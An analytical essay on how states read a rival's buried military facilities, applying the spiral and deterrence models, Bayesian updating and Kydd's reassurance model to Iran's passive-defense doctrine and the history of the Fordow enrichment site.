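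Japan is a harder case for both models than Germany, because its leaders seem to have been greedy and afraid at the same time. They wanted to dominate China and its neighbors partly because they expected a war with the West and lacked the raw materials to fight one. By 1941 they could have avoided war with the United States only by giving up their domination of China, and Jervis writes that they saw this as sacrificing the nation's survival. Their fear was real, but no promise the United States could reasonably have made would have removed it, because they thought Japan needed other people's territory to be safe.

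In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that the solution for an insecure state is "not so simple". A solution would have been even harder to find for Japan in 1941. Reassurance works best with a state that could feel safe without taking anything from its neighbors, as Upland could if it had only its missiles to protect.

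## What evidence separates the two readings, and what should a state do while unsure?

A tunnel should make an observer more suspicious only if an aggressive rival is more likely to dig one than a fearful rival is. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much more suspicious. Take the chance that a rival is aggressive and digs, and divide it by the chance that a rival of either kind digs. With A for an aggressive rival, S for a fearful one that seeks only security, and T for a tunnel:

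P(A | T) = P(T | A) × P(A) / [P(T | A) × P(A) + P(T | S) × P(S)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(A), the prior, is the observer's belief before the digging, and P(A | T) is its belief afterward.

### An invented example

Suppose Lowland's ministers do not know whether Upland is aggressive or fearful. Before any digging, they put the chance that it is aggressive at 0.3 and the chance that it is fearful at 0.7 (all numbers here are invented). They think an aggressive Upland would dig with probability 0.9. A fearful Upland that nobody has threatened would dig with probability only 0.1, because tunnels are expensive and it sees little need for one.

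The chance that Upland is aggressive and digs is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The chance that it is fearful and digs is 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. These add up to 0.34, so the chance that Upland is aggressive, given that it dug the tunnel, is 0.27 / 0.34, or about 0.79, up from 0.3.

Now suppose Lowland has spent the past year threatening to bomb Upland's missiles, so a fearful Upland would dig with probability 0.7. The second product becomes 0.49, the total becomes 0.76, and the answer falls to about 0.36. Lowland's threats have removed most of the information that the same tunnel would otherwise give about Upland's motives.

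The threats also reduce how much can be learned if Upland doesn't dig. When Upland leaves its missiles in their sheds, the chance that it is aggressive falls from 0.3 to about 0.05 if it wasn't threatened, but only to about 0.13 if it was.

Ministers who assume that everyone knows Lowland is harmless will use 0.1 where they should use 0.7, and can arrive at 0.79 even if their arithmetic is correct. They will make the same error if they count Lowland's threats but overlook those from a third country.

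Even the correct answer of 0.36 is higher than the prior. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) used a formal model of an arms race to show that a military buildup can rationally make other states more afraid, without any psychological bias. So a government that becomes slightly more suspicious when it sees a tunnel may be reasoning well.

No government has a table of how often fearful states dig, and the formula cannot supply one. The formula also leaves old disagreements mostly intact. On seeing the threatened Upland's tunnel, a minister who started at 0.7 would move only to 0.75, and a colleague who started at 0.3 would move only to 0.36. The formula is useful mainly because both ministers have to state what they think a frightened government would have done in order to use it.

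### Six tests

One tunnel may show little, so an observer needs other evidence. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes, Jervis advised people debating policy to ask what behavior by the adversary would bear on their competing views. For a buried facility, an observer can check at least six things.

| What to check | Deterrence reading predicts | Spiral reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
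| Timing against threats | The state digs when its project needs shelter, even if nobody has threatened it | The state starts digging, or digs deeper, after a threat or an attack |
| Ordinary assets | It buries the suspect project and leaves most other things exposed | It also buries command posts, fuel stores and civilian shelters |
| Declared or hidden | It hides the site until others find it | It admits that the site exists and gives some account of it |
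| Access for inspectors | It refuses them or shows them only harmless rooms | It admits them if it can keep the details from potential attackers |
| What happens when pressure eases | It digs faster or demands more | It slows down, stops or accepts limits |
| What is inside | Equipment for taking something from others, or for a project it denied having | What it said was there, or things it needs to survive an attack |

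Timing is hard to use as evidence because the date that matters is the date of the decision, which outsiders rarely know. Engineers may plan a large tunnel years before a satellite photographs the first cleared ground. An aggressive state may also dig just after a threat, because it has learned that somebody noticed its project. Iran began work at Behjatabad six months after the bombing of June 2025, which fits the spiral reading, but a government with aggressive plans would also have wanted better shelter by then. Digging that began before any threat is more informative. It counts against the spiral reading unless the state had an older reason for fear, such as a past invasion.

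The test of ordinary assets can be wrong in either direction. A government planning a war would also bury its command posts, to survive the retaliation. A fearful government with little money might bury one thing first, probably whatever its rivals had threatened to bomb. The test works better once a state has had the time and money to protect more than one site.

Secrecy is probably the weakest evidence of the six, since a fearful state also hides things. A fearful state does have one reason to announce a shelter, since a secret shelter cannot discourage an attack. But it could announce the tunnel and keep the layout secret, and an aggressive state could do the same.

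Inspections are more useful, but mostly when the state accepts them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a threatened but fearful Upland has a 0.3 chance of giving inspectors full access, and an aggressive Upland has a 0.05 chance. Acceptance would lower the probability that Upland is aggressive from 0.36 to about 0.08. Refusal would raise it only to about 0.43, because most fearful governments in this example would also refuse. Lowland could improve the test by making acceptance less dangerous, for instance by agreeing to inspectors from a neutral country who report whether they found a weapon but not where the rooms are.

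Easing the pressure on a rival can reveal a good deal about it, but may be risky. Yoder (2019), in *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism*, models a declining state that withdraws from a region and removes the constraints on a rising state. A hostile rising state is then tempted to change the regional order, so one that still cooperates gives better evidence of its intentions. But if the rising state turns out to be hostile, the declining state learns this after it has left.

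The result can be ambiguous too. A fearful state may dig as fast as it can during a pause because it expects the threats to return, while a patient aggressor may stop digging for a year in the hope of further concessions. A short pause in the threats therefore reveals less about the rival's motives than several years of restraint would, but few governments will offer that to a rival they distrust.

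A buried facility's contents sometimes settle which reading is right, as when a tunnel is full of hospital beds. But missiles can deter an invasion or support one, and outsiders often learn what is inside only after deciding how to respond. Secrecy and refused inspections also overlap as evidence, since fear of bombing can explain both.

### How sure does a government have to be?

Lowland's ministers will have to choose a policy before the evidence is complete. Schaub describes two possible errors. One is failing to deter a rival that is inclined to act. In early 1950 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, publicly placed South Korea outside the area the United States would defend, and North Korea invaded that June. The other error is deterring a rival that was not going to act, which may waste effort or provoke it. Schaub's example is Khrushchev, who put nuclear missiles in Cuba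 to deter what he believed was a coming American attempt to overthrow its government. The example is debatable because the United States had sponsored an invasion of Cuba the year before, but the missiles were certainly provocative.

Let L_A be the loss from conciliating an aggressor and L_S the loss from threatening a fearful state. Let p be the chance that the rival is aggressive, and suppose for now that a policy matched to the rival costs nothing. Firmness then does harm only if the rival is fearful, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_S. Reassurance does harm only if the rival is aggressive, so its expected loss is p × L_A. Firmness is better when

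(1 − p) × L_S < p × L_A,

which is the same as

p > L_S / (L_A + L_S).

Two governments with the same belief can therefore be right to choose opposite policies. Here are two more invented cases, both with p at 0.36.

In the first case, Upland's tunnel will hold long-range guns that could close Lowland's only port. Upland is poor and has no allies, so if Lowland threatens it needlessly, the two countries will have a few bad years of trade. Put L_A at 80 and L_S at 20. The threshold is then 20/100, or 0.2, and Lowland should be firm, because its expected loss is 12.8 from firmness and 28.8 from reassurance.

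In the second case, the tunnel will hold a few short-range missiles that could do Lowland limited damage. But Upland also has enriched uranium, and its ministers are debating whether to build a bomb. A threat might persuade them to build it. If L_A is 20 and L_S is 80, the threshold is 0.8, and Lowland should offer reassurance, which has an expected loss of 7.2, compared with 51.2 for firmness. Even a belief of 0.79 would not quite justify threats.

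A minister can support firmness in the first case while thinking that Upland is probably harmless, or oppose it in the second while thinking that Upland is probably aggressive. People who disagree about policy toward a state that buries its facilities often accuse each other of being naive or paranoid about the rival, when they may instead disagree about how much harm a mistake would do.

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the policy depends on whether ministers remember Lowland's own threats. Those who forget them will calculate 0.79 and threaten again, while those who remember them will calculate 0.36 and try reassurance.

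The closing-window argument is a claim about L_A in the rule. As an aggressor digs, L_A grows and the threshold falls, even if p stays the same.

The assumption that a matched policy brings no loss is optimistic, especially for firmness, because stopping an aggressor may require a war, as it probably would have in 1938. The threshold depends on how much worse the wrong policy is than the right one, so the loss under the right policy must be subtracted from the loss under the wrong one. Suppose that in the first case firmness toward an aggressive Upland would itself bring a loss of 70. Conciliation would then be only 10 worse. With L_S still at 20, the threshold rises from 0.2 to about 0.67, and a belief of 0.36 no longer justifies firmness.

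### Van Evera's four conditions

The rule doesn't include a way to estimate its numbers. Van Evera's MIT OpenCourseWare handout helps with this by listing four conditions that affect whether threats or concessions work better.

The first is the rival's aims, which determine p. He makes an exception for aggressors who do not see themselves as aggressors, so a government using the rule should be careful about counting a rival that sincerely believes it is the victim as an ordinary aggressor, even if that rival does want its neighbor's land.

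The second condition is whether the rival's claim is legitimate. Conceding to an illegitimate claim raises L_A because it sets a wider precedent and leads the rival to infer a wider weakness. A state's claim that it may build a shelter on its own soil is about as legitimate as such claims get, but it is much weaker if the shelter is for a plant the state had promised not to build. But the rival may not see the difference, and Van Evera thinks standing firm is more dangerous when the rival sincerely believes its illegitimate claim.

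Third, the rival's strength matters. A strong state is more likely than a weak one to think that its threats, rather than the merits of its case, won it a concession. Letting a great power bury its facilities without complaint may therefore encourage it more than letting a small country do so.

The last condition is whether the resources at stake are cumulative, as the Sudetenland was. Van Evera points out that a state may redefine its aims once it has gained such resources. This is a problem for the rule, which treats the rival's character as fixed. A government might correctly judge that its neighbor is fearful, let it become much stronger, and find ten years later that it has become ambitious.

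Van Evera does not say how to weigh the conditions when they conflict. If a strong state has a legitimate claim, for example, its strength is a reason for firmness, but its claim is a reason for concession. A government has to decide how much each matters in the case it faces.

### A rival that is both greedy and insecure

The rule also assumes that the rival is one type or the other. Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, argues that the spiral and deterrence models overlook other types, most importantly the insecure greedy state. By "greedy" he means what others call expansionist or aggressive. He treats greed and insecurity as separate features, each a matter of degree. Japan in 1941 fits neither the deterrence model, which assumes a rival that is greedy and secure, nor the spiral model, which assumes one that is insecure but not greedy.

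The two features can also have a common source. Glaser notes that a state may exaggerate the danger it is in because it doesn't recognize that its own greedy policies provoked the alliances against it. Such a government would sincerely say that it dug its tunnels because its neighbors encircled it, while they would sincerely say that its conduct led them to do so.

If a rival is both fearful and greedy, every policy carries a risk. Firmness may restrain its greed but increase its fear, which Glaser says makes war more likely because insecure states are less willing to compromise, take more confrontational positions in crises and have more reason to start a preventive war. Reassurance may reduce the fear but tempt the rival to take what it wants.

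In his 2024 essay, Glaser suggests that Russia may be such a mixed state. On this interpretation, Russia wanted Ukraine well before NATO moved toward admitting it, and NATO's approach then added insecurity as a second motive. In 2008 NATO officials promised Ukraine eventual membership, but the alliance did not admit it. Glaser thinks this may have frightened Russia without doing enough to deter it. He also thinks that if Russia is mixed, the West probably never had a good way to prevent the invasion. A compromise between firmness and reassurance is therefore not necessarily safer than choosing one.

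A mixed rival, one that is both greedy and afraid, can look much like a rival whose type is unknown. Glaser says the two problems differ in principle but can lead to the same policies. The difference matters when new evidence arrives. If Lowland is unsure whether Upland is greedy or afraid, a good inspection might settle the question. If Upland is both, a perfect inspection would confirm that, and Lowland would still have to choose which danger to make worse.

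The most promising response is for a state to strengthen its defenses without threatening what the rival needs to survive. For example, Lowland could fortify its mountain passes and spread its aircraft over more bases instead of buying heavier bombs. That would make an invasion harder if Upland is greedy, and give Upland little new reason to dig if it is insecure.

This works only if what the rival covets is separate from what it considers vital to its security. Glaser's counterexample is Taiwan, where even purely defensive weapons would look threatening to China because they would make the island harder to coerce and might encourage it to declare independence. China regards preventing independence as a matter of its own territorial integrity, so the United States cannot protect Taiwan in a way that China would see as harmless.

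Moderate pressure may also help a state learn what its rival wants. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that is unsure of a rising state's aims, and finds that limited containment short of war can make the rising state's cooperation more informative. A state that expects to be attacked as soon as it looks hostile will try hard to look friendly whatever its aims, but it has less to gain by pretending if it faces only mild and predictable pressure. Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* similarly argues that the possibility of limited conflict can help potential adversaries give credible assurances. Both results come from formal models, however, and a frightened government might mistake limited containment for the first stage of an attack.

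### Kydd's model of reassurance

The central result of Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that two fearful states can reassure each other, even when neither knows that the other is fearful, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A fearful state has more to gain from lasting cooperation, while an aggressive state gives up a chance to exploit the other each time it cooperates.

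Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate the model with simple payoffs. Two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and neither sees the other's choice first. A fearful state gets:

- 2 if both cooperate
- 1 if it competes while the other cooperates
- 0 if both compete
- −1 if it cooperates while the other competes

An aggressive state has the same payoffs except that the first two are swapped, so it gets 2 for exploiting the other state and 1 for mutual cooperation. In a single round, it does better by competing, whatever the other state does.

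Let t be a fearful state's trust, the probability it assigns to the other state also being fearful. If it expects a fearful counterpart to cooperate, cooperating has an expected value of 2t − (1 − t), and competing has an expected value of t. Cooperating is better only when t is above one half. Below that, two fearful states may end up competing even though both would prefer to cooperate.

Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round in which all the payoffs are multiplied by a number α. If α is very small, an aggressive state will cooperate to win the other's trust and exploit it when the stakes are higher. If α is too large, a fearful state will not risk cooperating. For a range of values in between, only fearful states cooperate, so two fearful states can identify each other and cooperate in the second round.

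With these payoffs, an aggressive state prefers to take its gain at once when α is greater than 2t. A fearful state with trust below one half is willing to cooperate when α is less than 2t / (1 − 2t). The second threshold is larger than the first as long as there is any trust at all. Kydd therefore concluded in 2005 that fearful states can reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with", which contradicts scholars who think states must always assume the worst.

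However, the range can become extremely narrow. When t is one third, α can be anywhere from about 0.67 to 2, but when t is 0.05, it can only be between 0.10 and about 0.11. Two very suspicious governments would have to choose a first step of almost exactly the right size, and they lack the estimates of each other's gains and losses needed to do so.

For a buried facility, the first step has to be a concession that an aggressor would hate to make but that a fearful state could survive if it proved a mistake. Kydd (1997) notes that a concession with no military value is only cheap talk, because an aggressive state would make it too. A tour of the entrance hall is probably such a concession. A full map of the tunnels would be convincing but might let Lowland destroy the missiles. Upland might instead let inspectors count the missiles in one hall, while Lowland stores its heaviest bombs far from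 the aircraft that carry them. Kydd also finds that weak states, and states that would suffer especially from arms races and war, are the most likely to signal good intentions by not building.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model with 321 participants, nearly all undergraduates, who played for money at Purdue University. Each player knew their own type but only the odds that their partner shared it. The model's basic mechanism worked, in that cooperation was a better sign of a fearful player when the first-round stakes were higher. Fearful players made up fewer than 60 percent of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. Pairs of fearful players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were moderate.

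But trust mattered much more than Kydd had predicted. When players had only a one-in-three chance of meeting a fearful partner, pairs of fearful players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. These players knew the exact odds and payoffs and risked a dollar or two. A government deciding whether to show its missiles to a country that has threatened to bomb them knows much less and has far more to lose.

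## Does Iran's passive-defense doctrine explain its buried nuclear sites?

Iran officially explains its tunnels with a doctrine called passive defense. Since 2003 a state body, the Passive Defense Organization, has worked to make the country harder to damage by bombing, sabotage or hacking. Iran cited passive defense in the 2009 letter that disclosed Fordow. The doctrine gives Iran a reason to bury almost anything it values. It explains less well why Iran kept its enrichment plants secret, and it does not explain why Iran later made highly enriched uranium at Fordow.

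### From the war with Iraq to the Passive Defense Organization

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and in the eight-year war that followed, the two countries fired ballistic missiles at each other's cities. Iran got Scud missiles from Libya and North Korea to fire back. Atashjameh (2024) recounts in *Passive Defense Measures in Saving Iran's Ballistic Missile Arsenal* that after the war, sanctions and a weak air force led Iran to rely on missiles to deter attack, so the missiles had to be able to survive an attack. Iran began building tunnels for them in 1993, under an agreement with North Korea that produced up to 18 missile bunkers. Iran Daily's *Top cmdr. calls passive defense 'strategic necessity' after 12-day war* reports that in 2025 Iran's top commander was still citing the war with Iraq as proof that the country needs passive defense.

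Iran was burying missiles nine years before the public learned of its enrichment plant at Natanz, so it did not invent the passive-defense doctrine as a cover story for Fordow.

The American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 led Iran to create the Passive Defense Organization that October. MEMRI, which translates Middle Eastern media, quotes Gholamreza Jalali, the Revolutionary Guards general who has long run the organization, as saying that Iran began setting up passive defense councils in all state facilities that year on the orders of Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei. *Iran's Passive Defense Organization*, a Washington Institute analysis, suggests that Iran may have feared it would be the next target.

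By law the organization plans and supervises protection against cyber, biological, chemical, radioactive and economic threats. It designs and hardens nuclear sites and provides their external security, but it also has duties in finance, industry, telecommunications, energy, food and transport. By about 2018 it had its own budget of $34 million a year. That is very little for such broad duties, but the armed forces or the agencies that ordered the work had paid for its projects for most of its history.

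Khatam al-Anbiya, an engineering conglomerate that the Revolutionary Guards control, does much of the digging. It builds civilian tunnels, roads and water schemes, and its subsidiaries did much of the construction at Fordow, according to The National. Because the same conglomerate does both kinds of work, it is even harder to tell a tunnel's purpose from above.

Iranian officials have also described the attack they fear. Jalali Farahani and Hashemi Fesharaki (2010), in *Mobilization and Passive Defense*, wrote that the enemy wants to change Iran's political system by crippling infrastructure until people suffer and become discontented. On this view, a power station needs protection partly because a blackout could turn Iranians against their rulers. The organization later applied the same thinking to the internet. The Washington Institute reports that Jalali blamed the messaging app Telegram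 for instigating protests, and that the organization's cyber headquarters coordinates online surveillance of citizens.

This makes Iran harder to reassure than the typical fearful state in the spiral model. Jalali treats bombing and domestic protests as parts of one foreign campaign, and a foreign government that promises not to bomb Iran still cannot promise that Iranians will not protest.

The doctrine also extends beyond Iran's territory. Jalali said in 2017 that his organization was working closely with Syria, Iraq and the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah, and the Iranian government treats passive defense as part of its "regional resistance doctrine". Israel would hardly see helping Hezbollah survive as purely defensive. Jalali's organization is the institution that best supports the spiral reading of Iran, but it also serves policies that Iran's neighbors have good reason to fear.

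### Jalali's account in November 2025

Jalali gave his fullest recent explanation in a podcast interview on 8 November 2025, five months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. He said Iran had spent 20 years building missile bases and depots deep underground and inside mountains, because its planners gave priority to missile and aerospace forces. He also said he had personally proposed the protected design for nuclear sites. Iran International's *Iran passive defense chief says underground missile sites largely intact* (2025) quotes him as saying, "The shadow of war was present from the very beginning of our activities." IFP News' *Iran says underground missile, nuclear infrastructure remains intact after US-Israeli strikes* reports that Iran fortified Fordow and Isfahan after weighing threats such as American bunker-busting bombs.

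The interview also covered banks, fuel stations and cameras. Two large banks had shared a core software platform with unfixed weaknesses, and cyberattacks hit two banks during the June war. Jalali said his organization had designed a safer system and found the money for it, but that other bodies had to carry it out. Engineers had redesigned the fuel-station network after earlier failures so that one fault could not shut it down nationwide. Jalali warned of security holes in imported surveillance cameras.

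A man who has spent his career on fortifications has an interest in telling the public that they worked, so his claims that the bombs did little damage deserve caution. His account of the motive is more credible because it agrees with what Iran told inspectors 16 years earlier and with his organization's legal remit. The New York Sun's *With an Assist From North Korea* (2025) reports secondhand that North Korea provided on-site help with tunnels at Natanz and Isfahan from 2005, which would also match his figure of 20 years.

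But 20 years goes back only to 2005, and Iran was already building Natanz underground in 2002. Jalali's account can explain why Iran later protected its nuclear sites more heavily, but Iran had decided to put enrichment underground, in secret, before the organization he speaks for existed.

### The disclosure of Fordow

The public learned of Natanz in 2002, after which Iran declared the plant and let inspectors in. According to a senior American official quoted in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), this made Natanz a poor place to produce material for a bomb. Inspectors would notice if Iran enriched uranium to weapons grade there, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would conclude that it was doing so. The obvious alternative was a second, secret plant, so Western intelligence agencies looked for one and found a site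 in a mountain near Qom.

On 21 September 2009, Iran wrote to the IAEA that it was building a new pilot plant to enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. It said it had a sovereign right to protect sensitive nuclear facilities by means that included passive defense. Four days later, Barack Obama, Nicolas Sarkozy and Gordon Brown accused Iran of building the plant in secret for years. In the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Obama says the plant's "size and configuration" are inconsistent with a peaceful program. Sarkozy threatened sanctions if Iran had not changed course by December.

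The official at the briefing said Iran had recently learned that its secret was out, which would make the letter an attempt to pre-empt the accusation. But American intelligence analysts, asked in the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* why Iran had revealed the site when it did, answered "We do not know." Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's nuclear agency, came close to confirming the official's version when he said that by reporting the site Iran had "pre-empted a conspiracy" to expose it (The Washington Times, 2009).

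Salehi said that Iran had deliberately chosen the mountain site for protection against air attack (Arab News, *Iran discloses location of nuclear site*). He also said that putting the plant beside a military base saved the cost of another air-defense system (PBS, 2009).

Iran gave its detailed explanation in a letter of 28 October, which the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (GOV/2009/74, 2009) quotes. Iran wrote that growing threats of attack had led it to prepare "contingency centers" for various organizations. Because Natanz was among the threatened targets, the nuclear agency had asked the Passive Defense Organization for one of these centers so that enrichment could continue if Natanz were bombed. According to the letter, the agency received the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 and then began building the plant.

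American officials based their argument mainly on the size of the Fordow plant. Iran designed it for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, compared with 54,000 planned for Natanz. The U.S. government judged that the plant as designed was too small to fuel a civil power reactor but could make about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. The 2015 nuclear deal later limited Fordow to 1,044 centrifuges.

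This argument is good but not decisive. Natanz was running fewer than a tenth of its planned centrifuges in late 2009, so a plant of Fordow's size could have replaced most of the enrichment that an attack would then have stopped. In its letter, Iran claimed only that enrichment would continue, not that Fordow could fuel a reactor by itself. Calling Fordow a "pilot" plant was odder, because Iran already had a much smaller pilot plant at Natanz, as Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* points out.

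Iran's legal defense depended on when it decided to build Fordow. In 2003 Iran accepted a rule, modified Code 3.1, requiring states to tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as they decide to build it. Iran announced in March 2007 that it would no longer apply the rule. If it decided to build Fordow later that year, it could at least argue that it had no duty to report the site. The IAEA rejected this argument because a state cannot drop the rule on its own, and found Iran's silence inconsistent with its obligations even if Iran's dates were correct.

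The IAEA also doubted the dates Iran gave. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Several governments told the IAEA that design work on the plant had begun in 2006. Design work that early would contradict Iran's letter, but the early construction alone does not, because the letter describes Fordow as an existing, prepared center that Iran's nuclear agency took over.

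New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* called the fear of attack a "disingenuous" excuse for secrecy, while Inter Press Service argued that new evidence dated the decision to mid-2007 and contradicted the American charge. But that evidence was what Iran had told the inspectors, so it could not confirm Iran's account.

### The archive Israel took in 2018

Iranian documents that Israel seized in early 2018, often called the nuclear archive, changed the argument about Fordow. In *Summary of Report*, Albright, Pabian and Stricker present the Institute for Science and International Security's view that Iran began building the site as early as 2002 under the code name Al Ghadir. They say it was part of the Amad Plan, a program to make five nuclear weapons that missiles could carry. The plant would have raised low-enriched uranium to weapon grade, producing enough for one or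 two bombs a year.

The archive includes a photograph of the support buildings, which the analysts date to 2004 or earlier, and tunnel diagrams that match the entrances visible in satellite images. It also contains a draft order that would have made the Defense Ministry, instead of the civilian nuclear agency, responsible for enriching uranium from 3 percent to over 90 percent.

The archive does not cover the plant after 2003, when Iran reorganized the program. For the later period, Albright and colleagues rely on what some inspectors saw in October 2009. Workers were stripping the pipes out of one of the two centrifuge halls and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the machines. The Iranians said they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium.

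Some inspectors suspected that the feed area was cramped because its designers expected highly enriched uranium. Containers of that material have to be small, because too much of it in one place can start an accidental chain reaction, while containers of natural uranium can be large. On this interpretation, Iran was hurriedly turning a weapons plant into a civilian one after the site was exposed.

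The IAEA's public report from the following month mentions none of this. It says inspectors saw every part of the plant and that it matched the design Iran had declared. Albright and colleagues say the inspectors' suspicions stayed private at the time. They concede that others reject the weapons interpretation and that some evidence contradicts it.

The disputed evidence is in several hands:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it indicates | What is in dispute |
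|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's letters of 2009 | The IAEA, which published extracts | The nuclear agency took over a protected site in 2007 as a backup for Natanz | The date and the purpose |
| Satellite images | Commercial companies, which sell them | Construction in 2002–2004 and again from 2006 | What the early tunnels were for |
| Intelligence on the plant's design | The governments that briefed the IAEA | Design work began in 2006 | Outsiders cannot check it |
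| The nuclear archive | Israel | A weapons plant begun by 2002 | Iran denies that it ever designed the plant for anything but low-enriched uranium |
| Original engineering drawings | Iran | They could settle the purpose | The IAEA asked for them in 2009 to check Iran's account |

In 2009 the same institute had a different view. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-purposed*, Brannan thought that Fordow had started as an ordinary military tunnel, one of many in the country, and that the nuclear agency probably took it over after March 2005. This was a reasonable judgment from satellite images and press reports, and close to what Iran would say a few weeks later. Because of the archive, the institute changed its view of why the military dug the tunnel. In both of its accounts, and in Iran's, the military hands the site to the civilian agency.

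If the archive is genuine and the institute reads it correctly, Iran's letter left out the most important fact about Fordow, that its builders meant it to help make bombs. This is strong evidence that Iran wanted nuclear weapons around 2002, but weaker evidence of why it wanted them. Iran started the plan's centrifuge project in 1999, when Saddam Hussein still ruled Iraq.

The halt to the weapons program in 2003 is just as ambiguous, because either a frightened government or an ambitious one could have decided to stop. By the end of that year, Saddam's fall had removed one reason for wanting a bomb, and the American army on Iran's border had made getting caught with a weapons program far more dangerous.

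### Timing, ordinary assets, secrecy and access

The six tests for reading a buried facility give a mixed result for the years up to June 2025. The timing gives some support to the deterrence reading, because Iran was building Natanz underground before the invasion of Iraq and before the threats to Natanz that its letter cites. But Iran already had reason to be afraid after the missile war of the 1980s. It also sought more protection whenever pressure rose. When the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, Iran replied that it would build new and more secure facilities, according to CSIS.

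The ordinary assets that Iran protects are the best evidence for the spiral reading. A government guarding only a bomb project would not have spent 20 years on missile depots or worried about fuel pumps. But the protection has been very uneven. Jalali said missiles had priority. In November 2025, Tehran's public shelters were metro stations, car parks and basements, some of which still needed better sanitation. Officials had not publicized them for fear of causing panic.

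The buried missiles are not purely defensive. Daniel Schatz, a Middle East analyst, told The National that hardening them preserves Iran's ability to threaten Israel, the Gulf states and international shipping. Iran's list of buried assets shows that its leaders expected a war, but not who they thought would start it.

Iran advertised some of its underground missile bases but concealed its enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. It unveiled one missile base in 2015, and *US intelligence says Iran not building nuclear bomb* (Tollast, 2025) describes another that it showed off in March 2025. Fear of bombing alone cannot explain the difference, because a missile base is as obvious a target as an enrichment plant. Missiles deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them, whereas a hidden enrichment plant is useful mainly if nobody is monitoring its output.

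Iran may have had an innocent reason to hide its second enrichment plant. Announcing it would have brought more sanctions, because the UN Security Council had been demanding since 2006 that Iran stop enriching altogether. Iran also declared some underground work without anyone exposing it first. In August 2009, it told the IAEA that it planned to put an analytical laboratory in an underground storage area at Isfahan. Still, the deterrence reading predicts that Iran would declare a laboratory and hide a plant that could produce bomb material.

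Iran has a better record on access than on disclosure. Inspectors entered Fordow five weeks after the first letter, saw all of it, took photographs and samples, and arranged to come back regularly. A fearful state with a backup plant might have allowed the same. But by then, refusing would have meant keeping inspectors out of a site under international scrutiny, and Albright and colleagues argue that Iran considered inspections worth accepting to keep the site.

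Inspectors had poorer access to the rest of the program. In 2009 Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider rights to look for undeclared activities. Iran applied the protocol under the 2015 deal but stopped in 2021, after which the IAEA lost its continuous record of Iran's nuclear activities, according to The Cipher Brief's *Why Iran's Nuclear Program Cannot Be Dismantled from the Air*.

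### The 2015 deal as a test of eased pressure

The 2015 nuclear deal offered Iran sanctions relief in return for limits on its program. It capped enrichment at 3.67 percent and the stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms, and turned Fordow into a nuclear technology center, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Iran agreed not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years.

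Inspectors confirmed that Iran kept its commitments at Fordow. The IAEA (2016) reported that by January 2016 Iran had removed all nuclear material from the site and gathered the remaining centrifuges in one wing. Iran converted some of them to produce stable isotopes, which are not nuclear fuel. A year later the IAEA (2017) verified that Iran had moved the surplus centrifuges and their infrastructure to monitored storage at Natanz. The IAEA was also receiving 25 percent more images and data each day from its remote surveillance systems than before the deal.

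Iran kept to some of these limits even after the United States left the agreement in May 2018. Fordow's centrifuges were still not enriching uranium when Albright and colleagues published their findings in 2019. A government that had signed only to escape sanctions had little reason to keep to them once the sanctions returned, although it may have hoped that Europe would offset some of the loss.

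It is much less clear whether Iran stopped digging. The deal restricted uranium and equipment, so Iran could comply with it and still dig. The two dates Atashjameh gives for the missile program's underground work don't help much. Iran showed its underground missile base in October 2015, before the deal took effect, and in February 2019, after the United States had withdrawn, a commander stressed building underground production lines.

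Between those dates, the Passive Defense Organization had its own budget. In November 2016 Ali Shamkhani, the secretary of Iran's top security council, said that Iran would press ahead with its regional doctrine while seeking more trade. Passive defense work evidently continued, but this is weak evidence of Iran's motives because the calm lasted less than two and a half years.

Negotiators also failed to get Iran to close Fordow, which Albright and colleagues say has no credible civilian justification. Iran removed the uranium from the halls but insisted on keeping them, and it could put them back to use fairly quickly. Iran's behavior when pressure eased favors the spiral reading, because it accepted strict limits and did not press for more enrichment, but it kept the means to reverse course.

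### What Iran made inside

In 2009 Iran told the IAEA that Fordow would enrich uranium to no more than 5 percent. By June 2025 it was enriching uranium there to 60 percent, and its total stock at that level had passed 400 kilograms. CSIS also reports, as an unconfirmed finding, that samples from Fordow in 2023 contained uranium at 83.7 percent, close to the 90 percent usually called weapon grade. General Michael Kurilla, the American commander for the region, estimated that Iran could produce its first 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium in about a week.

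A backup for Natanz would not need to do this, so of the six tests, the one on the facility's contents provides the strongest evidence against Iran's account of Fordow.

Iran's buried sites do not show that it had decided to build a bomb, and American intelligence agencies thought it had not. They judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003, and they said in September 2009 that the discovery of Fordow did not contradict this. They also thought Iran's civilian nuclear agency was responsible for Fordow, even though the plant was on a military base.

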